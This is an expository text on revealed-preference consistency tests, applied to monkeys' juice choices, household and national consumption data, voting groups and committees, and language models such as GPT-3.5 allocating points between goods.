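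To test transitivity, Pastor-Bernier and colleagues checked whether a monkey that usually took bundle D over C, and C over B, also usually took D over B. Across 153 such comparisons, the monkeys went against the predicted ranking in between 0 and 13 percent of trials on average, while a random chooser would do so half the time. Many of these comparisons were easy because the better bundle contained more of both juices. Six were harder because the better bundle had less of one juice, so a monkey that considered only that juice would have chosen the other bundle.

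They also tested the economist Kenneth Arrow's version of the weak axiom, which says that removing options from a menu shouldn't change which of the remaining ones the chooser prefers. In choices involving three bundles, they measured 33 new points for four pairs of liquids. According to a summary by the Higher School of Economics (2020), all 33 fell within the margin of error of the existing curves.

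This method can reveal a dislike of mixtures, which purchases on budget lines can't establish because they always have another possible explanation. The monkeys' indifference curves for blackcurrant juice and apple squash bent the opposite way from most, which means that a mixture was worth less to them than its parts. The method also tests whether the animal wants more of a good, which GARP has to assume. When the researchers added lemon juice, yogurt or salt water to a bundle, the monkeys needed extra blackcurrant juice to make up for it.

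In another part of the study, the monkeys drank 100 to 175 ml of grape juice before they started choosing. Afterwards, they gave up less blackcurrant juice to get more grape juice. This resembles the outcome devaluation test, since the grape juice lost value outside the choices. The test would have been stricter if the monkeys hadn't received the juice they chose on every trial, because they could have learned during the session that they enjoyed grape juice less.

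Pastor-Bernier and colleagues describe these preferences as stochastic, meaning that a monkey chooses the better bundle more often but not always. It is also unclear whether the preferences exist before the monkey chooses. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, which reports a similar experiment with people, notes that the number and presentation of options can affect preferences, so people may construct their preferences as they choose.

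The same laboratory also looked for the preferences in the brain. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves of Revealed Preference Theory*, recorded from 694 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that is involved in reward, and 441 of them changed their activity during the task. Some neurons' activity changed steadily from lower indifference curves to higher ones but stayed about the same along each curve. One neuron responded about equally to two bundles on the same curve, although one had 0.15 ml more grape juice and 0.3 ml less blackcurrant juice than the other. It responded more strongly to a bundle on a higher curve, even though that bundle had less blackcurrant than one of the first two bundles and less grape than the other.

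A neuron like this combines the amounts of the juices in the way that the monkey's choices do, which makes it much closer to a quantity that ranks the options than anything researchers have found in the worm. Stauffer, Lak and Pastor-Bernier report in *Smarter than humans* that dopamine signals in monkeys are also transitive. These results support the mentalist reading more than another pass on GARP would. But at least some of the orbitofrontal neurons signalled the value of whichever bundle the monkey chose, regardless of the alternative, so their activity may reflect a decision that other neurons have already made. To show that such a signal helps produce the monkey's choices, researchers would have to change it and see whether the choices change too.

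## Tests on households, populations and other groups

Many of the records economists test come from more than one chooser. A survey lists what a household bought, national accounts list what a country bought, and the roundworm study tested averages over different sets of worms. Treating such a combined record as one shopper's purchases can mislead, because the record can be inconsistent when every member is consistent, and consistent when the members are not.

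### Adding up purchases

Ann and Bob each have $8 a day. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and on Tuesday the prices swap. Ann wants four apples before anything else and spends what is left on oranges, so she buys (4, 2) on Monday and (4, 0) on Tuesday. Bob wants four oranges first and spends the rest on apples, so he buys (0, 4) and then (2, 4). Both pass GARP. Together they buy (4, 6) on Monday and (6, 4) on Tuesday. On each day they spend $16 when the other day's total would have cost $14, so their combined purchases fail GARP, with a CCEI of 0.875.

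A group can also pass when one of its members fails. Cat makes the inconsistent shopper's purchases, (2, 3) and then (3, 2), while Dan buys mostly whichever fruit is cheaper, (6, 1) and then (1, 6). Their total is (8, 4) and then (4, 8), which is double what the consistent shopper bought, so it passes.

The table shows how much more or less the other day's bundle would have cost.

| | At Monday's prices | At Tuesday's prices | GARP |
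| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | $4 less | $2 more | Passes |
| Bob | $2 more | $4 less | Passes |
| Ann and Bob | $2 less | $2 less | Fails |
| Cat | $1 less | $1 less | Fails |
| Dan | $5 more | $5 more | Passes |
| Cat and Dan | $4 more | $4 more | Passes |

A person's purchases on two days are contradictory if, on each day, the bundle she bought on the other day would have cost less. Ann and Bob each avoid a contradiction because the other day's bundle was not cheaper on one of the days, but that day is different for each of them. When their costs are added, the other day's bundle is cheaper on both days, so their combined purchases are contradictory. Cat's purchases are contradictory, but the cost differences between Dan's bundles are large enough that Cat and Dan's combined purchases are not. If every member's purchases are contradictory over the same two days, the group's combined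 purchases are too.

Ann and Bob each choose reasonably, but together they buy more of each fruit on the day it is expensive. The price change makes one of them better off and the other worse off. On Monday, when apples are cheap, Ann has money to spare and spends it on oranges. On Tuesday, when oranges are cheap, Bob has money to spare and spends it on apples.

### When a total behaves like one shopper's

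In 1953 W. M. Gorman worked out when a group's total purchases must fit a single ranking if each member's own choices do. At any given prices, everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way, however rich they are. Moving a dollar from one person to another then leaves the group's purchases unchanged, so they depend only on prices and on how much money the group has. The condition is strong, since rich and poor people usually spend an extra dollar differently.

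A second condition allows tastes to differ. Each person must divide her money in proportions that don't depend on how much she has, and her share of the group's income must stay fixed. Suppose Eve always spends three quarters of her money on apples, Finn always spends three quarters of his on oranges, and each has $8. On Monday Eve buys (6, 1) and Finn buys (2, 3), and on Tuesday they buy (3, 2) and (1, 6). The totals are (8, 4) and (4, 8). At any prices the pair spend half their money on each fruit, so their combined purchase always maximizes the number of apples times the number of oranges, although neither has those preferences.

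Now suppose Finn has all $16 on Monday and Eve has all $16 on Tuesday. Finn buys (4, 6) and Eve buys (6, 4), and the pair's combined purchases fail GARP. Neither person's tastes changed, and the pair had the same amount of money on both days.

Samuelson described a third case in 1956, in which a family pools its money and redivides it each day to maximize the same function of its members' utilities. The family's total purchases would then fit a single ranking, no matter who earned the money. But this assumes that the family already has a settled view of how to trade one member's welfare against another's, which is close to assuming that it has preferences.

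Without conditions like these, theory places very few restrictions on total demand. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that an economy in which everyone maximizes utility can have almost any pattern of excess demand, meaning what people want to buy minus what they want to sell. So if total demand fails GARP, that is not evidence that the individuals are inconsistent.

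### A country treated as one shopper

In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Varian (1982) presented his version of Afriat's test and applied it to total US consumption after the Second World War, and the data passed. In *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference*, Hammond and Traub (2010) summarize this result by saying that a representative American had spent some 30 years "walking up an income expansion path", the series of bundles that someone buys as she gets richer.

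Rising incomes make a pass of this kind almost automatic. Suppose a country spends $100 million on apples and oranges when both cost $1. The next year apples cost $1.02, oranges still cost $1, and the country spends $103 million. The first year's bundle would cost at most $102 million at the new prices, so the country could still afford it. But any bundle that costs $103 million in the second year would have cost at least about $101 million in the first, more than the country spent then. The second year's bundle is therefore revealed preferred to the first year's, but not the reverse, and the country passes whatever it buys. This happens whenever spending grows faster than the price of every good.

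Bronars devised his random chooser with this problem in mind, to ask whether GARP has any power on aggregate data like Varian's. The answer depends on how many pairs of years could conflict, and Alston and Chalfant report a count for an annual series of US data in *Consumer Demand Analysis According to GARP*. The later year's spending would have covered the earlier year's bundle in 581 pairs, but the earlier year's spending would have covered the later bundle in only 73. Two years can directly contradict each other only if each year's spending would have covered the other's bundle, so at most 73 pairs could have shown a direct contradiction. Alston and Chalfant add that the count shows where violations are possible, not how likely they are.

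Small price changes weaken the test even when budgets cross. In an example that Alston and Chalfant adapt from the economist John Gross, someone has $10,000 to spend in each of two periods. She spends 10 percent on the first good and 90 percent on the second, then reverses the proportions. The prices are $99 and $101 in the first period and $100 each in the second. She fails GARP, but her CCEI is 0.992, and she would have passed if she had bought just 0.81 more units of the first good in the second period. The violation is small despite an almost complete reversal of taste because the prices hardly changed.

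Economists have tried to make the test harder by removing the effect of growth. One way is to assume that a 10 percent rise in spending would raise purchases of every good by 10 percent, and then look for contradictions in what remains. Andreoni and colleagues describe a 1988 study by Mansur and McDonald that made an assumption of this kind and found 27 years of aggregate consumption data broadly consistent. Quarterly figures for Australian purchases of beef, lamb, pork and chicken from 1970 to 1988 passed GARP, but when Alston and Chalfant imposed the proportional assumption on the last 48 quarters, several of those quarters conflicted. They calculated that the smallest changes in taste that would restore consistency were, on balance, towards beef and away from chicken, the opposite of what most observers believed had happened. The proportional assumption may have been wrong, since people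 don't necessarily buy 10 percent more of every meat when they spend 10 percent more on meat.

Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford relied less on assumptions. They used British household surveys to estimate how purchases at each year's prices vary with total spending, then compared predicted purchases at the spending levels where contradictions are easiest to find. According to Andreoni and colleagues, the data still largely passed. This is much better evidence than the pass Varian reported, though it concerns typical purchases in each year, not those of any particular household.

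The result also depends on how statisticians compile the totals. *Revealed Preference and Time Series Analyses of U.S. Macroeconomic Aggregates* (2004) reran Varian's tests on US consumption series built by the old and new national accounts methods, and found that the change of method affected earlier conclusions about whether the data satisfy GARP. Missing data can also produce a false failure. In *Non-parametric Tests of Consumer Behavior in Transition Economies*, Mekhtiev and Boisvert studied food consumption in five cities of the former Soviet Union, where people also bought food in private markets that researchers could hardly observe. They concluded that the conventional test can wrongly reject rationality there.

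Passing even a demanding test on accurate data would not show that a country has preferences. Its total purchases are the sum of separate choices by millions of people, and some of those people change over the years the data cover. The average purchases of a crowd of Becker's random consumers can also be consistent. A ranking fitted to the total is also a poor guide to how well the country is doing. If Gorman's condition holds, total purchases are the same whether the money is evenly shared or a few people have most of it, so the ranking counts both distributions as equally good.

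### A population as a mixture of rankings

Another problem is that some surveys interview different households each year. Echenique and colleagues point out that to run a GARP test on such data, researchers must either add households together or match similar ones across years. According to Andreoni and colleagues, Famulari grouped households from a US expenditure survey of 1982 to 1985 into representative households, almost all of which passed.

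Another approach drops the representative household and tests whether a mixture of people, each with her own fixed ranking, could have produced each year's spread of purchases. With the Monday and Tuesday budgets, a person contradicts herself when she buys at most 2⅔ apples on Monday and at most 2⅔ oranges on Tuesday. Suppose one survey finds that 70 percent of people buy at most 2⅔ apples on Monday, and a second survey of the same population finds that 70 percent buy at most 2⅔ oranges on Tuesday. At least 40 percent of people must have done both and are therefore inconsistent, although nobody was interviewed twice. If the two percentages add up to 100 or less, it is possible that nobody did both, and the population passes.

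Ann and Bob correctly pass this test because half the pair is in each group. The test doesn't use their total, which failed GARP. But Cat and Dan also pass, because Cat is in both groups and Dan is in neither, which gives the same two percentages. Separate surveys can't show that the same person accounts for both.

*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (Youmbi, 2024) applied a test of this type to the UK Family Expenditure Survey, with more goods and proper allowance for sampling error. The data contradicted the standard model, in which everyone has a transitive ranking. They fitted a looser model, in which each person compares bundles two at a time and may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Failing this test is more informative about individuals than a failure in total demand, because no distribution of stable, transitive rankings could have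 produced it. This inference still rests on Youmbi's explicit assumption that the population's tastes didn't shift between surveys.

### Households with more than one ranking

The unitary model assumes that a household has one ranking. The main alternative is the collective model, which Pierre-André Chiappori introduced in the 1980s and developed with Martin Browning in a 1998 paper. It assumes only that each member has his or her own ranking and that the household's decisions are efficient, meaning that no other affordable purchase would have made one member better off without making another worse off. The members' influence can change with prices and incomes. If Ann earns more this year, the household may buy more of what she likes, which is rational under the collective model.

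This freedom makes the model hard to refute. In 2007 Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Frederic Vermeulen derived a version of GARP for it and showed that refuting it for a two-person household takes at least three goods and three observations. With only two goods, say apples and oranges, Ann might care only about apples and Bob only about oranges, and then any purchase that spends the whole budget is efficient. With only two shopping trips, Ann might have decided one and Bob the other, so neither made two choices that could conflict.

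Three goods and three shopping trips can be enough. Suppose that each day one fruit costs $4 and two others cost $1 each, and a couple buys 5 of the expensive fruit and 1 of each of the others, for $22. The expensive fruit is apples on Monday, oranges on Tuesday and pears on Wednesday. On each day, the bundles bought on the other two days would have cost $10 each, so the couple could have bought both and had $2 left.

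If each partner had liked his or her share on Tuesday or Wednesday at least as much as Monday's, they could have bought both of those days' bundles on Monday, given each partner the preferred share, and spent the last $2 on something extra. Monday's purchase would then have been inefficient. For it to be efficient, at least one partner must like Monday's share better than either of the others. The same holds for Tuesday and Wednesday. Each of the three days must therefore be some partner's single favourite, which is impossible with only two partners. No pair of rankings fits the purchases, no matter how the partners' influence shifts from day to day.

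The same three purchases would pass if the household had a third member, because each day's purchase could be a different member's favourite. Adding members has the same effect as giving a single chooser more rankings, and any set of purchases passes if there are as many rankings as purchases.

When researchers have compared the two models, the single ranking has generally fit couples' purchases less well. Browning and Chiappori used Canadian expenditure data to test a prediction about compensated price rises, like those in the rat experiments. If a buyer maximizes one utility function, a compensated rise in the price of apples must affect purchases of oranges as much as the same rise in the price of oranges affects purchases of apples. Single people's purchases were consistent with this symmetry, but couples' were not. Couples departed from it only in the limited way that the collective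 model allows. That model explains the difference by a single shifting balance of influence between the two partners.

That method assumes equations of a particular form, and choosing the wrong form could itself cause a rejection. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen avoided this in a 2009 study by applying revealed-preference tests separately to each couple in a Russian survey that followed the same households for several years. The tests rejected the unitary model but not the general collective model, nor many of its more restrictive versions. A looser theory always fits at least as well, so they also calculated how often random purchases would pass each version.

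Another test, which doesn't use GARP, is whether a household's purchases depend on which member receives a payment. A household with one ranking should buy the same things either way. In the late 1970s the British government changed its support for families with children, moving a substantial sum from fathers' pay packets to a benefit paid to mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales reported in 1997 that spending on women's and children's clothing then rose relative to spending on men's clothing. The same pattern appeared when Finn's money went to Eve. Other changes in those years could have contributed, but a family with a single, settled ranking would have had no reason to change its spending because of who was paid.

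### Voting and deliberation

Some groups make one decision together, usually by voting, instead of adding up separate ones. Suppose three flatmates vote on which fruit to buy. From best to worst, the first ranks them apples, oranges, pears; the second oranges, pears, apples; and the third pears, apples, oranges. Apples beat oranges, oranges beat pears, and pears beat apples, each by two votes to one. Each flatmate's ranking is consistent, but the majority votes form a cycle, a possibility that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

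Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem extends the problem to other procedures. Suppose a rule turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. If the rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options using only how the members rank those two, then it always copies the ranking of the same member. A group can avoid cycles if one of these requirements is relaxed, for instance if its members' rankings are similar enough that the combinations that cause cycles never occur.

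Majority cycles are also rare even when members' rankings are unrelated, which makes it harder to learn from their absence. If three people each rank three options at random, a cycle appears only one time in 18. Their majority choices would therefore pass a test of transitivity 94 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for choices made by flipping a coin for each pair.

Laboratory comparisons of groups and individuals give mixed results. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2007) asked people to choose between gambles, one of which offered plainly better chances. Groups chose the worse gamble much less often than individuals did, and larger groups less often than smaller ones. John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling (1999) tested whether groups come closer than individuals to maximizing expected utility, and found little sign that they do. Neither experiment used GARP, but both concern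 consistency.

The results might differ because majority voting can correct individual mistakes but can't remove disagreement. Someone who picks wrongly one time in five passes a three-option test 84 percent of the time. If three such people share a ranking and decide by majority, the group errs only about one time in ten and passes 91 percent of the time. But three flatmates who never make a mistake will fail every time if their rankings form Condorcet's circle. In the gambles that Charness and colleagues used, everyone who thought it through would want the better odds, so group members had little to disagree about and could correct each other's mistakes. Attitudes to risk differ from person to person, which leaves more room for disagreement.

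### When a group has preferences of its own

The flatmates at least decide something together, whereas Ann and Bob only happen to shop on the same days. Christian List and Philip Pettit make a similar distinction in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on the two together. This account is functionalist, like Dietrich and List's view of mental states, so a group can be an agent if its organization plays the role that a brain plays in a person. A crowd of shoppers isn't an agent by this standard, but a company, a court or a well-run committee might be.

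They also argue that such a group's attitudes aren't always a simple tally of its members'. For example, a school's kitchen committee might order apples only if they are both fresh and cheap. The first member thinks they are both, the second thinks they are fresh but not cheap, and the third thinks they are cheap but not fresh. A majority thinks the apples are fresh and a majority thinks they are cheap, but a majority opposes ordering them. If the committee votes on freshness and price separately and orders the apples because both pass, its decision is consistent with those votes even though most members oppose it.

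List and Pettit think a group has to work in some such way to stay coherent over many issues, and that this gives it attitudes of its own. A sceptic could reply that the committee's "attitude" is only a record that its members agree to follow. But the record affects later decisions. If the committee has settled that these apples are cheap, it has to take that into account when it considers a dearer kind, even if most members privately disagree.

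A GARP test means roughly the same thing for a group like this as for a person, provided that the researchers test the group's own decisions and not the sum of its members' purchases. If the flatmates fail because their choices keep forming a cycle, they have no settled group ranking of the three fruits, though each of them has one. A pass is more ambiguous. A group in which one member makes every decision will pass whenever that member does, and Vince and Margie pass just by splitting every holiday equally.

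Changing the group's circumstances would help to separate these cases. If one member makes all the choices, the group's ranking should change when someone else replaces her. If the ranking comes from the group's procedures and past commitments, it should survive a change of membership and respond when the group as a body receives new information. A researcher could also show the members a contradiction in their record. A committee might then reopen the earlier vote and bring its decisions into line, which cannot happen when the group's record is just the sum of separate people's purchases. Such a committee may have a better claim to preferences than a group that passed the first time because its members didn't have to agree on anything.

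On the dispositional reading, that would be enough for the committee to have preferences. People who accept the mentalist reading will disagree about the committee much as they did about the scoring program, and those who think preferring involves feeling something will ask whether the committee is conscious. List himself argued in a 2018 paper that group agents are unlikely to be conscious, and no record of the committee's purchases could settle the question.

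## Tests on trained AI systems

Researchers have given language models the revealed-preference tests that economists designed for shoppers, and the models often do very well. A committee can have a ranking that none of its members holds, and with a language model it is harder to say who the members are, because the same model can answer as an economist in one conversation and as a child in the next.

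### GPT-3.5 with 100 points to spend

Chen and colleagues ran the first large test, on GPT-3.5. Each question gave the model 100 points to divide between two things, at rates that changed from question to question. For example, a point might buy 0.8 kg of meat or 0.2 kg of tomatoes. The choices covered four domains: two risky investments, money today or in a month, money for oneself or for a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. The researchers calculated one CCEI for each set of 25 questions and ran 100 sets in each domain. They also recruited 347 Americans and assigned each to this version of the test or one of two variations.

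| Domain | GPT-3.5 sets with no violation | People with no violation | Average CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Average CCEI, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | 95% | 61% | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Time | 89% | 79% | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Sharing | 81% | 52% | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| Food | 92% | 43% | 0.999 | 0.963 |

Luck doesn't explain the model's scores, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP on budgets like these. (With two goods, though, the test gives no separate evidence of transitivity.)

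The researchers instructed the model to act as "a human decision maker" and pick the solutions it liked most, and they discarded the replies in which it refused. One in 30 of the human participants received a bonus, which for the risk, time and sharing questions depended on their choices. The model received nothing, so its choices were about goods that a character in a prompt would get.

### A rule that fits the allocations

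A device that spends a fixed share on each good always passes revealed-preference tests, but GPT-3.5 wasn't doing that. Chen and colleagues fitted its choices with the same kind of utility function that fitted the roundworm's feeding. The function has a weight α on the first good and a substitution measure ρ, which is 0 for a chooser with fixed shares. GPT-3.5's ρ was between 0.47 and 0.52 in every domain, and it put more points on whichever good had the better rate.

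Its α was also close to a half, between 0.50 and 0.51. When both numbers are exactly a half, the formula reduces to the simple rule of dividing the points in proportion to the two rates. At rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the rule puts 80 points on the first good and 20 on the second. The fitted values put 80 on the first good for risk, 78 for time, 83 for sharing and 79 for food.

Dividing the points in proportion to the rates can't fail GARP either. If the rates are M and N and the chooser spends s points on the first good, it gets sM of the first and (100 − s)N of the second. The sum of the square roots of these amounts is never more than √(100 × (M + N)), and it equals that when the points are in proportion to the rates. The rule therefore always buys the affordable bundle with the largest sum of square roots. A program that only scales the two rates to add up to 100 would have scored higher than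 both GPT-3.5 and the people.

The fit doesn't show that GPT-3.5 used this rule, because a chooser that maximizes the sum of square roots would buy the same things. But GPT-3.5 varied its choices across the four domains much less than people did. People gave their own payment a weight of 0.74 against 0.26 for the stranger's, while GPT-3.5 weighted the two about equally. When choosing between today and next month, people as a group put nearly all their points on whichever date had the better rate. GPT-3.5 split its points in much the same way whether it was buying shares, tomatoes or money for a stranger. The halving device buys onions just as it buys apples, and the kind of good seems to have mattered little more to GPT-3.5.

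In a practice question for the food task, where the rates were equivalent to 0.8 and 0.2, the model put 20 points on tomatoes and the rest on meat. It explained that meat had the better rate and that "I personally enjoy meat". The proportional rule gives the same split without any liking for meat, and the fitted weight on meat in the main test was 0.501.

### Unfamiliar wording

GPT-3.5 was less consistent when the researchers quoted prices as points per unit (for example, 1.25 points for 1 kg of meat). They also listed eleven bundles and asked for the best one.

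| Domain | Average CCEI, units per point | Average CCEI, points per unit | Average CCEI, list of eleven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The random choosers' average CCEI was about 0.72, so GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on the sharing task with reversed prices. People's scores fell by only about 0.03 with the reversed prices and 0.01 with the lists, while the model's fell by about 0.15 in each case, so the lists themselves weren't the main problem.

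Chen and colleagues conjecture that the model falls back on phrases that are common in its training text. When the price wording is unfamiliar, the model may drift towards the middle because "50-50 split" is a common phrase. It may pick the first or last item in a list because "all or nothing" is also common.

Always splitting the points exactly 50-50 wouldn't lower the score, because that is what the halving device does, and it always passes. Always applying the proportional rule to the reversed prices wouldn't lower it either, because that produces equal amounts of both goods, as for someone buying pairs of gloves. Switching between the two habits can lower the score. Suppose that in one round the rates are 0.9 and 0.3, and the chooser follows the proportional rule and gets 22.5 of each good. In another round the rates are 0.7 and 0.35, and it splits its 100 points equally and gets 35 and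 17.5. The first bundle would have cost only 96 points in the second round, and the second only 97 points in the first, so the two choices contradict each other. We would expect a low score with reversed prices from a model that has several habits and nothing to settle which one applies.

The models with high scores may have learned what a sensible answer looks like from published experiments, many of which quote prices as units per point. The economists who took the chips-and-juice test had the same advantage. GPT-3.5 answered the researchers' comprehension questions correctly in both wordings, so it doesn't seem to have failed for lack of understanding. A better test would use goods, wordings and numbers that don't resemble those in published experiments.

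### Twelve newer models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models that were available in June 2026, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each question described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the model had to answer with a single letter. The study didn't use budgets or GARP.

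A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token A scores higher than token B by some gap, the odds of A over B are e^(gap ÷ temperature).

Buchanan and Foster note that economists use the same formula for people whose choices are partly random, with utilities in place of the scores. They could read the scores directly for seven of the models, and mostly estimated the odds for the other five by asking repeatedly.

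The match between the formulas doesn't show that the models have preferences, because it holds for every token a model produces, including its choice between "the" and "a". The scores do resemble the inner quantity a mentalist would look for, since rejected options get them too and changing them changes the choice. But each score belongs to a letter, and the letter can affect the choice more than the portfolio does. When the researchers described the same portfolio as both A and B, nine of the twelve models put more than 95 percent of the probability on one of the two letters, on average.

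The researchers consider this harmless when the portfolios are identical. It matters when they are nearly identical, because then the letter can decide. They therefore asked each question twice, with the portfolios swapped, and averaged the results before checking for consistency. On these averages:

- Every model gave the higher probability to a portfolio with a better return and less risk.
- When a model ranked A over B and B over C, it also ranked A over C between 86 and 100 percent of the time. Coin tosses would do so half the time.
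- Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than both of the others changed the odds between those two. The size of the effect varied greatly. The average score for Gemma 4, a Google model, corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, and the score for the smaller Llama 3.1 model from Meta corresponds to a factor of 1.2.

The last result doesn't violate GARP, because a model can favour A over B more strongly when C is present and still rank A first both times. The paper concludes that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity isn't. That seems a reasonable summary, though the order comes from averaging over two versions of each question, much as the worms' pass came from averaging over many worms. When a model is asked only once about two similar portfolios, its answer may depend on which letter labels each one.

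All twelve models were averse to risk, with estimates of β ranging from 0.003 to 0.011. The researchers valued each portfolio at its expected return minus β times its average squared return (the squared expected return plus the squared standard deviation). Given a choice between a portfolio that returns 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30 and one that returns 6 percent with a standard deviation of 10, a model with a β of 0.003 takes the first and a model with a β of 0.011 takes the second. For the models whose scores the researchers could read, this formula explained between 89 and 98 percent of the variation in the score gaps. That fit is better evidence of a stable tendency than a pass on GARP, because the formula describes a specific trade-off that the researchers could check on other portfolios.

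### Sampling settings

A low temperature can make a weak tendency look like a firm one. If a model's score for A is 0.4 higher than its score for B, it picks A 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 98 percent of the time at 0.1, and every time at 0, even though the scores are the same in each case.

Chen and colleagues ran their main test of GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0 and found similar CCEIs at 0.5 and 1, which suggests that the consistency of its allocations didn't depend on removing randomness. However, nearly 10 percent of the responses at a temperature of 1 were invalid, and the comparison excludes them.

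On the consistency reading, each setting produces its own record of choices, which passes or fails the test on its own. The odds of each choice are more useful for the dispositional reading, because a preference that holds 60 percent of the time is a weaker disposition than one that holds 98 percent of the time, whatever the setting.

### The weights, the role or the conversation

A GARP violation requires two choices by the same chooser. With a language model, there are at least three candidates for the chooser. One is the weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same across conversations. The others are a role that a prompt assigns, such as a cautious investor, and a single conversation, in which the model can see what it has already said.

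To check the power of their test, Chen and colleagues built 10,000 artificial records by mixing GPT-3.5's choices from different runs of the experiment, then did the same with choices from different people. At least 95 percent of the mixed human records violated GARP, compared with 8 percent of GPT-3.5's mixed records for choices about risk and food, and 26 percent for choices about time and sharing. GPT-3.5's choices across many conversations were thus close to those of a single consistent chooser, which suggests that the chooser is the weights, or at least the weights with that prompt.

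The researchers told the model to be a female, male, elderly, Asian or African American decision maker, a young child, or someone with an elementary or college education. Neither its consistency nor its estimated preferences changed significantly. Other roles seem to matter more. According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that assigning expert roles such as "biotechnology expert" and "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Seror (2024) applied GARP to moral choices by nearly 40 models and found that the choices varied between models.

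If we pool the choices a model makes in several roles, a failure doesn't tell us much, as with Ann and Bob's combined purchases. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency within that batch. But if we went further and counted every role, wording and conversation as a separate chooser, no two choices could ever conflict, just as they couldn't when we treated Monday's apples and Tuesday's as different goods.

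Whether to test a model in one role or across many depends on what we want to know. A bank that uses a model with one fixed prompt to advise its customers needs the model's choices to be consistent in that role, but not in others. If the question is whether the model has preferences of its own, passing in one role is weak evidence. An actor can play a miser consistently every night and still give away his wages. We would want to see a tendency that persists across roles, including roles that give the model a reason to choose differently.

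A model that answers 25 questions in one conversation can copy the method it used for the earlier ones, so its consistency may come from the transcript. Putting each question in a new session, as Buchanan and Foster did, rules this out. Chen and colleagues sent the 25 questions one after another without interruption, but the mixed records suggest that a shared transcript wasn't the main source of the consistency. Repeating a question at a temperature of 0 shows very little, because a program with no randomness gives the same answer each time.

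Andrews proposes a harder test, which describes the same budget in several ways and treats any contradiction between the answers as a real violation. Most studies instead compare scores across wordings. Buchanan and Foster tried three wordings, and the smaller Qwen 3 model from Alibaba was transitive in 96, 94 and 90 percent of cases. Each figure covers only one wording, so all three could be high even if the model ranked the portfolios differently in each wording.

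There is little evidence of this kind about the strongest recent systems. The August 2026 version of Andrews's paper lists three GARP studies of language models, the latest from 2025, so none covers a model released in 2026. Buchanan and Foster tested more recent models but excluded those that reason at length before answering.

### Whether larger models have coherent values

Expected utility theory requires more than GARP does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that someone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms behaves as if she maximizes average utility. One axiom, independence, is that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when both have the same chance of being replaced by a third gamble.

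Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) tested language models on these axioms and found widespread violations. Models that generated extra reasoning before answering violated the axioms much less. The models also avoided gambles with unknown probabilities, as many people do. Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) had found that newer models departed less from rational choice than older ones.

The improvement from reasoning is consistent with two explanations. The model may have a ranking of the options and need time to apply it. Or it may use the time to calculate each gamble's expected value, which a calculator could also do. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test the model on choices that arithmetic can't settle.

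According to Andrews, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that models develop more coherent values as they grow. They also found some of the resulting goals unappealing. If this is right, training produces values even though nobody designed it to, and they may not be the values developers would choose.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026), by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, disputes the original finding. According to its subtitle, the paper probes preferences through "parametric variation". Andrews says its stress tests found substantial incoherence, and he considers the strength of the original finding contested.

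The two results may not conflict. Mazeika's group found that coherence increases with model size, and a large model can be much more coherent than a small one while still contradicting itself often. The choice of questions can also produce a disagreement. Suppose a model has a clear ranking of ten outcomes but chooses at random between neighbours in the ranking. Only nine of the 45 possible pairs are neighbours, so its choices will match the ranking about 90 percent of the time across all pairs, but only half the time across neighbours. The model would look coherent in a study that compared very different outcomes, such as losing an umbrella and losing a house, but not in one that concentrated on outcomes close together in its ranking.

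Varying the amount on offer is a good way to find close calls, where the options are nearly equal. A model might pick three free lunches over an afternoon off, and an afternoon off over four free lunches. Neither choice looks odd alone, but together they imply that three lunches are better than four. A researcher who offered only three lunches would miss the inconsistency. Close calls also caused the most trouble in the portfolio results, where the models ranked most options consistently but were least reliable when options were nearly equal.

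Even if the coherence is real, it could come from the model's own values or from its knowledge of human values. Nearly everyone who writes about losing a house treats it as worse than losing an umbrella, so a model that predicts human text better should also better reproduce the rankings most people share. On the second explanation, a model's choices would fit a utility function because it had learned to describe people, and larger models' choices would be more coherent because they describe people better.

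One check would be to ask the model what a typical person would choose and compare those answers with its own choices. If the two always matched, its own choices would give no separate evidence that it has values. If they differed in a stable way across roles and wordings, the claim that it has values would be much stronger.

### Training a model to pass

The models tested so far passed or failed as a by-product of training for something else. Andrews proposes training models to satisfy the axioms directly. A program would generate budgets, ask the model to allocate its money, and calculate the CCEI of the answers. Training would then penalize the model more the further the CCEI fell below 1. Nobody would have to label the right answers, because Afriat's theorem guarantees that any set of choices without violations fits some utility function. A second model could look for budgets likely to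 produce violations. Andrews describes similar penalties for probabilities that don't add up and for choices that don't fit any combination of beliefs and tastes.

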